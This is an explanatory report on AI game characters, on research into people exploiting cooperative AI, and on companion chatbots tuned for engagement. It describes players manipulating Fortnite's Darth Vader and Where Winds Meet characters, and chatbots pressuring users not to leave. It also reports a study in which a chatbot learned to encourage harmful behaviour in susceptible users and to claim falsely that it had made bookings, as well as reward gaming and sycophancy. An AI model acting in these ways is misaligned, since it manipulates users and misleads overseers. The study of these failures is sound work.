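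Wei and colleagues also asked 24 regular players to compare F.A.C.U.L. with three alternatives: a randomly matched human teammate, AI teammates controlled by a command wheel, and playing alone. F.A.C.U.L. and the human teammate were the favourites for enjoyment and for help with winning. F.A.C.U.L. did particularly well on interaction, following commands and efficiency, and was by far the most popular choice for casual play. The AI teammates controlled by a command wheel came last on most questions.

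The researchers selected these 24 people partly because they already had experience with F.A.C.U.L. This ensured that they could compare all four options, but it probably favoured the AI, because people who dislike such a feature on first try do not usually become experienced users. An AI built to obey would also naturally follow commands better than a stranger with their own plans. The comparison with the command wheel is fairer, since both involve AI teammates and the main difference is how people control them.

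Ubisoft, a French game company, announced a voice-controlled experiment called Teammates in November 2025. Luo and colleagues say a few hundred people tested it, compared with 24 selected players in Tencent's test and a thousand or more in KRAFTON's. A larger test is more likely to reveal rare failures and unusual requests, but it does little to correct for bias in who took part.

### Free conversation compared with a menu

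All three companies bet that people would rather talk to an AI character than choose from a menu. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction* by randomly dividing 130 people into two groups of 65. Everyone played a new student organising a campus festival and completed the same seven tasks, including casual conversation, moving boxes with a partner, finding a lost key and negotiating a budget. One group chose from prepared lines and received scripted replies, while the other wrote freely to characters run by GPT-4.1-mini.

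| Average rating after the game | Prepared lines | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Overall experience | 5.82 | 5.65 |
| Sense of autonomy | 5.07 | 5.74 |
| Effort of expressing oneself | 3.60 | 4.75 |
| Uncertainty about responses | 3.46 | 4.17 |
| Ease of use | 6.10 | 5.41 |
| Trust | 5.85 | 5.47 |

Free text gave people a greater sense of autonomy but took more effort, and they found the game harder to use and trusted it less. The difference in average ratings of overall experience could be due to chance. Based on the published figures, free text is unlikely to have raised the average by more than about 0.1 points and may have lowered it by up to about 0.4 points. Free text also didn't significantly strengthen people's feeling that the characters were present with them.

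Hsu and colleagues suggest that the advantages and disadvantages cancelled out. In their analysis, greater autonomy raised the overall rating by about 0.16, while lower trust reduced it by 0.19 and lower ease of use by 0.40. As with the analysis of PUBG's bots, the link from these factors to the overall rating is uncertain, because someone having a bad time might give low marks for both trust and enjoyment.

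Free text added much more mental effort in some tasks than in others. When people designed a poster with a character's help, those who wrote freely rated the mental effort at 5.14, compared with 3.04 for those who picked from a menu. In the box-moving task, which most resembles giving orders to Ally, the ratings were much closer, at 4.33 and 3.84. Even so, 18 of the 65 people who wrote freely named this task as the least suitable for free text, more than named any other. Ten of the 18 said that a few fixed instructions would have been enough. But the free-text group also wanted to play this task again more than any other, so the awkward way of giving orders had not put them off cooperating.

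The participants in this study typed, while players of PUBG and Arena Breakout speak. Speech takes less effort and leaves both hands free, which matters in a shooting game. The study also changed both how players expressed themselves and how the characters produced their answers, so it can't show how people would have felt about typing to a scripted character or choosing prepared lines for a language model to answer.

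The results still help explain why Tencent's players disliked the command wheel while many people in this study wanted a menu. Moving boxes requires only a few instructions, which fit in a short menu. A large battlefield has hundreds of places to hide, so a short menu cannot list every order a player might need. Free-form speech is most useful when the possible requests outnumber the options that fit on a screen. A game could offer both, with a button for "follow me" and speech for "watch the window above the garage".

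### A human or a program as copilot

Games that require many rapid button presses can be difficult or impossible to play alone for people with limited use of their hands or arms. One solution is shared control, in which the player, or pilot, gives control of some buttons to a copilot. Xbox and PlayStation consoles let a second person act as the copilot, but that person has to be available whenever the player wants to play.

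In *Game Accessibility Through Shared Control for People With Upper-Limb Impairments* (Mascetti, Manzoni and colleagues, 2026), 13 people with upper-limb impairments tried both a human and a software copilot in Rocket League, a commercial game of football played with cars. A program merged the pilot's and copilot's commands into a single stream, as though one person were holding the controller. The software copilot also had access to the pilot's actions and the state of the game.

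Both kinds of copilot let people play by giving them fewer controls to manage. Pilots and human copilots talked, discussed tactics and felt they were in it together, but the pilots had to depend on someone else. Players with the software copilot were more independent, and some felt more competent. However, they sometimes confused the program's actions with their own.

This confusion is a particular risk when two partners control the same car. If the car suddenly jumps, the pilot may not know who made it jump and may learn the wrong lesson. A human copilot can clear this up by saying "that was me". Ally avoids the problem because it has its own character in the game, although a player who sees it run off may still wonder why. Mascetti and colleagues recommend that software copilots communicate with players, make their actions easier to understand and adapt to each person's abilities.

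Thirteen people are too few to show which kind of help most players with impairments would prefer, and a player's preference may change from one evening to the next. Someone with a friend in the room may want the company as much as the help, while someone home alone might not play at all without the software.

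## Fortnite's Darth Vader and other characters that players tried to manipulate

KRAFTON's testers mostly wanted their AI teammate to understand them and do what they asked. Some people who meet a talking AI character would rather make it swear, believe a lie or hand over a prize. Three releases between 2016 and 2025 drew many such attempts. Researchers have also found in economic experiments that people take advantage of a cooperative AI more readily than of a cooperative human. Most of the public incidents don't clearly confirm that finding, because what people stood to gain was different from in the experiments.

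### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that wrote like an American teenager, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company intended it for people aged 18 to 24 and told them it would get smarter the more they chatted with it. Within hours it was posting racist and antisemitic messages, some copied from users and others composed by Tay itself. It also insulted people, including the game developer Zoë Quinn. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours.

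Two days after Tay's launch, the Microsoft research executive Peter Lee apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by some users. He wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. At the end of the month, Tay came back online by mistake during testing, and Microsoft withdrew it again. Tay's successor, Zo, avoided politics and religion.

Microsoft did not say how many people took part. Tay posted more than 90,000 messages, but that figure includes harmless replies. Some of the attackers encouraged one another on the message board 4chan, so a fairly small group could have caused most of the trouble.

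Microsoft had tested Tay in user studies before the release, and about 40 million people in China were already using the company's older chatbot, XiaoIce. Neither the studies nor XiaoIce had prepared Microsoft for what happened on Twitter. People who agree to test a chatbot for its maker have little reason to embarrass the company, and if they do, the public doesn't see it.

### Darth Vader in Fortnite

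On 16 May 2025, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to its online shooting game Fortnite. A team that recruited him could speak to him during the match. Epic Games' *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025) suggested asking him about the Force or for a good strategy near the end of the game. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model wrote his replies, and a program from ElevenLabs spoke them in the voice of the late James Earl Jones, whose family had approved.

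Players got Darth Vader to swear the same morning. Wutz (2025), in *Predictably, Fortnite’s AI Darth Vader is already swearing*, reported it at 10:29 a.m. US Eastern time. PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* reports that Epic announced a fix at 11:19. GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* reports that Epic said it had made the fix within 30 minutes of the swearing. Both accounts can be right if Epic made the fix some time before announcing it.

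The fix dealt with only part of the problem. In another clip, Vader appeared to use an anti-gay slur. Epic said he was responding to a player's prompt about "carcinogens", and changed the system again. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) describes further clips with offensive remarks about LGBTQ+ people.

Epic had expected some of this. It told the newsletter Game File that it had given the model instructions and filters to prevent harmful replies, and that children could talk to Vader only if a parent switched the feature on. If a player repeatedly tried to make him break the rules, he would eventually leave the team, and the player could not recruit him again in that session. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* describes the internet as "loaded with people testing what they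 can make Vader say".

Some of the clips came from much milder conversations. One player chatted with Vader about a nearby Jeep, placed in the game as an advertisement, and he declared the Force a far more potent ally. Another said they had only asked whether he spoke Spanish, and he called the language a "useful tongue for smugglers and spice-traders". If that account is accurate, an ordinary question produced an insulting answer, so a player who posted an offensive clip was not necessarily trying to provoke one.

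Epic did not publish how many players tried to make Vader misbehave. It probably had a good estimate, because a system that ejects people for repeated attempts has to detect those attempts. The published clips show only that some attempts succeeded.

### Where Winds Meet

Where Winds Meet is a free martial-arts game set in medieval China, made by Everstone Studio and published by NetEase. Players can type or speak to dozens of its minor characters, and a language model writes the replies. The game ties rewards to these chats. For example, a character might ask the player to find a lost object and, if satisfied, become a friend who sends occasional gifts.

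*Where Winds Meet* launched worldwide on 14 November 2025. Three days later, Wccftech's *Where Winds Meet AI Chatbot NPCs Are Unironically The Game’s Best Feature* (2025) reported that players were already testing how far they could push the characters. The site's reviewer couldn't do this before the launch, when the characters only repeated set lines. *Where Winds Meet players are literally confusing AI NPCs into giving rewards* (Kicevski, 2025) reported that by 25 November players had learned to get characters to accept that an unfinished task was done. According to PCGamesN, the characters then thanked the players and sent them gifts.

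Many players talked to the characters without trying to get a gift. One asked what to cook with potatoes and ketchup, and the character recommended deep-frying the potatoes but pointed out that people in Song dynasty China had no ketchup. PCGamesN's *Wuxia action RPG Where Winds Meet rockets up the Steam charts* quotes players who rapped with a drunk, tried to turn a cook vegan and devised an advertising strategy for a woodcutter. Kotaku's *Where Winds Meet Players Are Finding Clever And Sexy Ways To Screw* (2025) reports that another player posted an erotic scene with a character on the game's Reddit forum, and the moderators removed it.

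It is unclear whether Everstone stopped players from claiming rewards they had not earned. Everstone Studio's *Version 1.2 (January 8th) Bug fixes and Optimizations* (2026) opens with well over a hundred changes, including some to mahjong and bag sorting, without mentioning the chat characters. The company may have changed them without announcing it. It may also have seen little reason to hurry, since the players were collecting gifts from computer characters and the jokes brought the game publicity.

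The player counts reported for *Where Winds Meet* don't show how many people spoke to a chat character or deceived one. Macao News reports two million players in the first 24 hours, and a speaker's page for the developers' conference GDC gives more than 15 million in the first month. NetEase later announced 100 million, including players of the earlier Chinese release. Inven Global's *'Where Winds Meet' Surpasses 100 Million Players Worldwide* notes that the company did not explain how it had counted them.

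### Hostility, curiosity and play

PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs* describes a player who convinced the character Zhao Dali that he had made the player's character pregnant. The player demanded child support, then told Zhao Dali that the child had died, and planned to reveal next that he was only a video game character.

On Reddit, the player asked whether anyone else had tried to break Zhao Dali "just to see if you could" and called his replies "kind of hilarious". The most popular answer suggested telling him that the child had come back as a zombie. These people were curious about the system's limits and were making up a ridiculous story together. Neither motive requires ill will towards Zhao Dali, but someone reading only the log might take the exchange for cruelty, because a person with ill will could have typed the same words.

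Some developers invite players to deceive their characters. In the announcement *NEW AI CONVERSATIONS NOW AVAILABLE*, SeymourMiles, a developer of the Fortnite game Escape Grul, suggested that players get secrets out of Grul by voice chat, trick him, or "just make him mad". A player who lies to Grul is therefore doing what the developer suggested. Darth Vader is a harder case because Epic invited players to talk to him but prohibited some of the results. Still, he is a villain in a game about shooting people, and players could reasonably assume that goading him was part of the entertainment.

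The clearest hostility was in the Tay case, and it was mostly directed at people. The users who got Tay to post antisemitic messages were using it to offend Jews and embarrass Microsoft, and may have had no feelings about Tay itself. Researchers can't distinguish this from anger at the AI if they have only a log of the abusive messages. The Creatures players who hurt norns for fun were targeting the artificial animals themselves, though some were also performing for an audience.

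To tell the motives apart, researchers would have to see what people do when circumstances change. A curious player should lose interest in a limit after finding it and move on to another. A playful one should prefer a clever or funny reply to a merely distressed one, and drop a joke that has stopped working. A hostile one should be more willing to repeat the same abuse, even in private and with nothing new to learn from it. These are tendencies rather than reliable tests, since people also repeat jokes and hostile people get bored. A company could look for them in its logs, but a 20-second clip usually ends when the player succeeds, so it doesn't show what the player did next.

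The people collecting unearned gifts had another motive, which was gain. It is the one that laboratory researchers have studied most closely.

### Exploiting a cooperative AI in the laboratory

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments, with 1,975 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, on why people cooperate less with machines. People may expect a machine to be selfish and so protect themselves, or they may expect it to cooperate and take advantage of that.

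The Trust game separates these explanations. Two players move in turn, for points worth two cents each.

1. The first player can stop the game, which gives both players 30 points, or hand the decision to the second player.
2. The second player can then share, which gives both 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

A first player who distrusts the second should stop the game. The second player has nothing to fear, because the first has already cooperated, so a second player who takes the 100 points is exploiting the first for an extra 60 cents.

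The researchers used three other games in which both players choose at once. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the partner does. Chicken is similar, except that both players get nothing if both defect. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation gives each player 100 points, while defecting guarantees 50, so a player can't gain by betraying a cooperative partner. Each person played against either an anonymous human or an AI and knew which. The AI's choices imitated those of earlier human players.

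| Decision | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human, with no statistically significant differences. As first players in the Trust game, they trusted the AI just as readily. But as second players, they shared with it less than half as often as with a human, a gap of 41 percentage points. Cooperation in the Stag Hunt did not differ significantly between AI and human partners. This is evidence against the idea that people mainly wanted to beat the AI, because they could have done so in that game by accepting 50 points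 instead of 100.

The evidence from the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken is weaker. Both gaps are 13 points, and Karpus and colleagues report p-values of .028 and .025 from one-tailed tests, which check for a difference in only one direction. That choice is defensible because they had predicted the direction, but with the more usual two-tailed test, both p-values would be just above the conventional limit of .05. In four further experiments that described the AI differently, people still exploited the AI in the Trust game, but more of them cooperated with it in Chicken than before. The researchers attribute this increase partly to people being more cautious and more willing to cooperate during the COVID-19 pandemic.

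In the last experiment, 326 people played a new game called Reciprocity. The first player takes a risk by continuing the game, and the second can then do the first player a favour that brings no extra reward. Finally, the first player keeps four stars, worth 50 cents each, or splits them evenly. After a favour from a human, 21 of 49 people shared (43%), compared with 11 of 51 (22%) after the same favour from an AI. Those who kept everything reported feeling significantly less guilty if their partner had been an AI.

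Karpus and colleagues call this behaviour "algorithm exploitation", but it is less obviously wrong than exploiting a person. A program cannot spend its points, so someone who takes them all might have concluded that nobody loses. In the follow-up experiments, the researchers told half of the participants that the AI earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it in the Trust game. The researchers acknowledge that an institution's income is not the same as a particular person's.

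### Other countries and newer AI

In a 2025 paper, Karpus and different colleagues compared participants in the United States and Japan using the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. The American participants again exploited artificial partners more than human ones and felt less guilty about it. The Japanese participants treated the two about equally and felt similarly bad about exploiting either. The readiness to exploit AI is therefore not universal. The researchers discuss Japan's traditions of attributing spirits to objects as one possible cause of the difference, but two countries are too few to show what causes it.

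Everstone may have useful data on the same question, because its game was available in China for almost a year before the worldwide launch. The English-language press mostly reported what players wrote on Reddit.

In 2025, Dvorak and colleagues published a larger experiment with 3,552 people, in which ChatGPT made decisions on behalf of a human player who received the winnings. Taking advantage of the chatbot cost a real person money, but people were still less fair, less trusting and less cooperative than when the human decided directly. So the belief that an AI has nothing to lose cannot be the whole explanation. People did not behave worse when they were unsure whether they faced a human or ChatGPT. The lower trust in the AI contrasts with the study by Karpus and colleagues, which had found no difference.

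Conversation and repeated play can remove the gap, as they did in Anwar and Georgalos's 2026 experiment with GPT-5.2. Karpus and colleagues' 2021 experiment used single encounters without communication, to keep reputation from affecting the results. Where Winds Meet is closer to the 2026 experiment, because players talk to characters and may return to them for weeks. From the laboratory results alone, one might have expected its players to behave better than the 2021 participants.

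### Do the public cases support the laboratory finding?

A public case would support the claim only if it showed that people gained something at an AI's expense and would have been less willing to do the same to a human. The people who provoked Tay and Vader won no points or money, though some may have enjoyed the attention. Where Winds Meet comes closest because its players did gain from deceiving characters, but the characters gave up nothing they could use themselves.

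None of the reports compares how players treat these characters with how they treat other people, and strangers also insult and deceive one another in online games. The press didn't have figures for how often players lie to Zhao Dali or to other people. If both rates were 5% of conversations, players would be no more willing to exploit AI than to exploit humans, but they might be if they lied to other people in only 1% of conversations.

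The clips cannot supply them, because the number of clips depends on three unknowns:

clips = attempts × share that succeed × share of successes posted

Suppose that 100 clips appear and that players post half of their successes, so there were 200 successes. These could have come from 400 attempts on a badly protected character that gives in half the time, or from 200,000 attempts on a fairly robust one that gives in once in a thousand times. Even 200,000 attempts, each by a different person, would involve only 1.3% of the 15 million people who played Where Winds Meet in its first month. OpenAI's public contest in Dota 2 was far more informative because the company published the failures as well.

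The study of Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy agent, offers a better comparison than any of the clips because people negotiated with both humans and Cicero in the same games. They lied to Cicero more often. This fits the finding that people exploit AI more readily than they exploit humans, although they may have lied to Cicero because it was winning.

Everstone could run a more direct test by randomly removing the gifts from some characters' tasks. If players then stopped falsely claiming to have done those tasks, most of them had been lying to get the gifts. If they kept telling characters with no gifts made-up stories about dead children and zombie sons, they were lying mainly for fun. To learn whether people treat AI worse than they treat one another, the company would also need to have humans play some of the characters and tell players which ones.

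## Chai, XiaoIce and chatbots tuned to keep people talking

Talking characters were one attraction in Everstone's large martial-arts game, but other companies sell only conversation with a chatbot. Several of them have judged their chatbots by how long people keep talking, and some have also used records of what people did in past chats to choose or train the chatbot's replies.

### XiaoIce and turns per session

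Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in May 2014 as a companion with the persona of an 18-year-old girl. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that the company measured XiaoIce's success by the average number of conversation turns per session. This average rose from 5 in the first version to 23 by August 2016, and was still 23 in 2018. Conversations between people averaged 9 turns in Microsoft's user study.

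A chatbot can lengthen a conversation by repeatedly answering "I don't understand, what do you mean?", which makes people explain themselves. Zhou and colleagues accept this, but argue that such tricks fail in the long run because few people return to a bland chatbot. They therefore averaged conversation length over one to six months. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that quickly books someone a ticket shortens that chat but gives the person a reason to come back.

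However, a long-run average reveals only the tricks that put people off, and it can also rise because people leave. Suppose half of a chatbot's users average 10 turns per session and the other half 30, for an average of 20. If half of the first group quit, the average rises to about 23, although nobody is talking for longer. Microsoft's count of active users also grew from 2.9 million to 660 million, but Zhou and colleagues use "active users" to mean subscribers, so the count doesn't show how many people were still chatting. Later versions also reached more countries and added features such as voice calls. The rise from 5 to 23 turns per session therefore doesn't show how much of the increase came from better replies.

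*From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) takes the high average and the longest sessions as evidence of XiaoIce's value to users in their daily lives. The record session lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and had 7,151 turns, or about four a minute. Even XiaoIce's developers evidently did not think longer chats were always better. Zhou and colleagues report that they set a 30-minute timeout on sessions so that people would take breaks for the sake of their health.

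### How Chai turned user behaviour into a reward

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Microsoft used session length mainly to guide its developers, but Chai built user behaviour into the program that picks each reply. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe the method:

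1. Chai collected 50 million partial conversations. Each ended with a reply from the chatbot, and Chai's records showed what the user had done next.
2. The researchers labelled each reply 1 (engaging) or 0 (not engaging). Under one rule, a reply earned a 1 if the user went on to send at least two more messages. Under another, it earned a 1 unless the user pressed the button for a different reply.
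3. They trained a small language model, GPT-2, to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it. This was the reward model.
4. For each new message, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the program sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

Under the first rule, the first three replies in a five-reply chat get a 1 and the last two get a 0. No one has to judge the replies, so labels cost almost nothing. But the last replies get a 0 even when the user left for an unrelated reason, such as a bus arriving. Such cases roughly even out over millions of conversations, but a reply that sensibly brings a chat to a close will get a 0 almost every time.

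Chai tested a reward model by running an A/B test of the chatbot with and without it and comparing the length of users' conversations over at least 12 hours. The best version lengthened conversations by about 70%. To measure retention, the researchers divided new users into groups of at least 10,000, gave each group one version for a month, and recorded who was still using the app on day 30.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in chat length | Change in requests for another reply | Change in day-30 retention |
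|---|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the chat | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users stayed for a month with the ordinary chatbot, about 11.2%, 12.5% and 13.0% would stay with the three reward models. The gap between the last two could be due to chance.

Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find replies captivating will talk longer and come back more often. All three reward models increased both chat length and retention. But the model that lengthened chats most improved retention least, about half as much as the model that hardly lengthened them. Chat length and retention therefore can't both be accurate measures of how much people value a chatbot.

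Users' star ratings were also a poor guide to chat length. People gave the top rating, four stars, to 84% of the replies they rated. Choosing replies likely to earn four stars lengthened chats by only 1.2%, which could be due to chance, while choosing replies likely to earn at least three lengthened them by 9.8%. Avoiding replies that people disliked seems to have mattered more than finding the ones they liked best. Chats also became 3% shorter when the researchers delayed every reply by one second.

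### A longer chat that the user regrets

An invented case shows how the first labelling rule can go wrong. Late at night, someone tells a chatbot that they ought to sleep but can't stop thinking about an argument with their sister. Suppose that people in this situation respond to two candidate replies as follows:

| Candidate reply | Send at least two more messages | Are glad of the reply the next morning |
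|---|---|---|
| "Leave it for tonight and call her after breakfast." | 20% | 75% |
| "What did she say? There must be more behind it." | 70% | 35% |

A reward model that predicts whether the chat will continue scores the replies 0.20 and 0.70, so the program sends the second. The morning plays no part, because the company has no record of it. If the company did ask people the next day, it could add their answers to the score with some weight *w*:

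first reply: 0.20 + 0.75*w*

second reply: 0.70 + 0.35*w*

The first reply scores higher only if *w* is greater than 1.25, so a company that weighted the two measures equally would still send the reply that most people regretted.

Selecting among candidate replies can greatly change a chatbot's manner without changing the underlying model. Suppose one in five of the replies a chatbot generates is prying, and the reward model always scores those highest. With four candidates, the chance that at least one is prying is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. With 16 candidates it is 97%. In Chai's tests, going from 4 candidates to 16 lengthened chats by about another 14%, but the researchers kept to four because generating more would have been slow and expensive.

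### How companion apps answer a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with each chatbot and then sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells per app, 1,200 in all, and looked for emotional pressure to stay.

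| App | Farewells met with emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. It falls to 31.2% with Flourish, a wellness app that the researchers included as a contrast because they expected it to behave well.

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other chatbots said they would suffer if left alone, demanded an answer, hinted at something interesting still to come, or described physically holding the user back. A few carried on as if no one had said goodbye. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chatted with popular characters picked at random, and some may have been meant to be jealous or clingy. The pressure would then be part of the role, but a user who wants to leave still has to deal with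 it.

Of the five apps, Chai had the lowest rate of pressure at goodbye, even though it had published its method for lengthening chats two years earlier. How an app handles goodbyes is therefore a poor guide to how its maker trained it. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the pressure comes from training, developers' instructions or something else.

The researchers found that users said goodbye in only 11.5% of conversations on Flourish and 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. If the rates on the other five apps were similar, those apps would apply emotional pressure at the end of about 4% to 9% of conversations. People said goodbye more often in long conversations, so the heaviest users would encounter this pressure more often.

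To test whether the pressure worked, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then told them to say goodbye. The chatbot either wished them well or used one of five tactics, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of these ways and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

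| Chatbot's answer to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
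| Says it exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people talking longer. The paper's headline figure, an increase of "up to 14×", is for messages sent after the chatbot promised one more thing. The increase is so large partly because people who got a neutral goodbye hardly wrote anything. The same tactic kept people in the chat for an extra 82 seconds.

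In much of the additional conversation, people were still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 of the chats in which people had answered one of the five tactics, and in 75% of them the person said again that they were going. Many were polite, even when the chatbot had described grabbing their arm, and one person offered to talk again after eight that evening.

In another experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 but left expected enjoyment at about 57, so people didn't stay because they expected to enjoy the chat. The tactic worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one. With the more forceful tactics, anger led people to write more, often to object.

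The participants said goodbye because the researchers had told them to. People with a real reason to leave, such as a train to catch, might have ignored the chatbot, and people who hear the same line every night might learn to ignore it. According to De Freitas's 2026 abstract of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, people are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity if they think the chatbot is trying to manipulate them.

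### Does engagement track value?

Companies have a reasonable case for using engagement as a measure of quality. People are free to leave, and they usually spend more time on things they like. Usage records also cover everyone, including the many people who don't answer surveys. An unhelpful chatbot should lose its users, so a company that wants them to return has a reason to treat them well.

The newest large study partly supports this. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from human annotators' choices of the more engaging reply. Predictions of whether a user would write again within ten minutes, or give a thumbs-up, helped select training examples. In week-long A/B tests, seven of eight new versions raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth,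 which reflects how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4% in depth, which is the amount of use per user. Over the same period, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, an improvement that people would probably endorse.

The reward model rated replies from one version, V12, above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons based on users' conversations, well above the usual 50% to 65%. In the live test, however, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. V12 had learned to produce replies that the reward model scored highly rather than replies that users liked, and Meta now treats a rate above 65% as a warning. The A/B test revealed the problem because engagement fell. If a version had raised engagement while making users worse off, the same test would have counted it as a success.

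The farewell experiments show that this can happen, at least for a minute or two. The promise of one more thing kept people about six times as long as a neutral goodbye did, without making the chat more appealing. People's freedom to leave would not have corrected this, because the begging and the arm-grabbing made them much more inclined to quit the app, but the promise did not. A company that watched both session length and departures would drop the crude tactics and keep the subtle one. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that tactics people don't recognise as manipulation are particularly pernicious for this reason. His participants did rate the promise as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but apparently didn't mind enough to quit the app.

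The evidence fits a limited version of the companies' case. Engagement is useful for detecting replies that annoy people, as Chai's retention figures suggest, but much less useful for distinguishing good replies from those that are merely hard to ignore. Chai could have tested this by asking a random sample of each group, a day later, whether they were glad they had stayed. That would still miss slower effects, such as changes in loneliness.

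### Training on hearts and thumbs

Ratings are more deliberate than chat length, but a developer may still choose them partly because they predict continued use. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's AI assistant on heart reactions, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to still be using the assistant in the second week. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of messages with a heart went with 8% higher odds of staying. If 20% of people normally stay, those odds correspond to about 21% staying. The link may also come from the people rather than the replies, since people who already like the assistant are more likely both to send hearts and to return.

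The researchers built a reward model that predicted hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3). They then compared three versions in a live A/B test.

| Weight given to hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

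People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The model learned to say goodbye, sometimes just after the user had said hello. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

Chai's labels count against replies that end the chat, while Meta's heart reactions favoured such replies. Neither signal showed whether the user was ready to stop, so training on Chai's labels could make a chatbot prolong a chat the user wanted to end, and training on Meta's heart reactions could make it end one the user wanted to continue.

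People may also like replies that harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Where the conversation showed that a distortion had happened, ratings were above average for distorted beliefs but well below average for distorted value judgements and actions. One possible explanation is that people regret a bad decision once they see its results, but don't realise when they have come to believe something false. If so, a company that trained on ratings given before users saw the results would reward bad advice.

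### Learning to target susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated the effects of repeatedly training a chatbot on user ratings. A language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings, then repeated the process with the updated version.

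In one setting, users discussed problems such as drug use with a chatbot therapist. Most approved of sound advice, but a small group approved when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to identify these susceptible users from background details, such as a hint that someone was easily led, and to encourage only them, even when they made up just 2% of users.

A simplified calculation shows why such a small group matters. Suppose 98 of 100 users approve only of sound advice and the other two approve only of encouragement.

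| Chatbot's policy | Approving users |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 98 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 2 |
| Encouragement only for the susceptible two | 100 |

Training for approval favours the third policy as soon as the chatbot can recognise the two susceptible users. A company that looked only at the average would see approval rise from 98% to 100% and conclude that the product had improved. Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. Models trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored about the same as the original model on tests of toxicity and sycophancy (flattering people and agreeing with them), because the tests were unlikely to contain the details that set off the harmful advice.

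The remedies had mixed results. Making safety examples up to 75% of the training data did little to reduce the harmful advice, though it improved the test scores. Having another model filter out bad conversations helped more but could backfire. When a booking tool failed, the unfiltered chatbot learned to claim falsely that it had made the booking. With the filter, it learned instead to talk people out of the trip, which is harder to notice.

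The experiment used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward harmful replies, so it can't show how many real users would reward such replies or how strongly. It does show that a chatbot can learn to treat users who do so differently from everyone else, so a company can't rely on their rarity to prevent harm.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related problem with real users after it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, and it later withdrew GPT-4o altogether.

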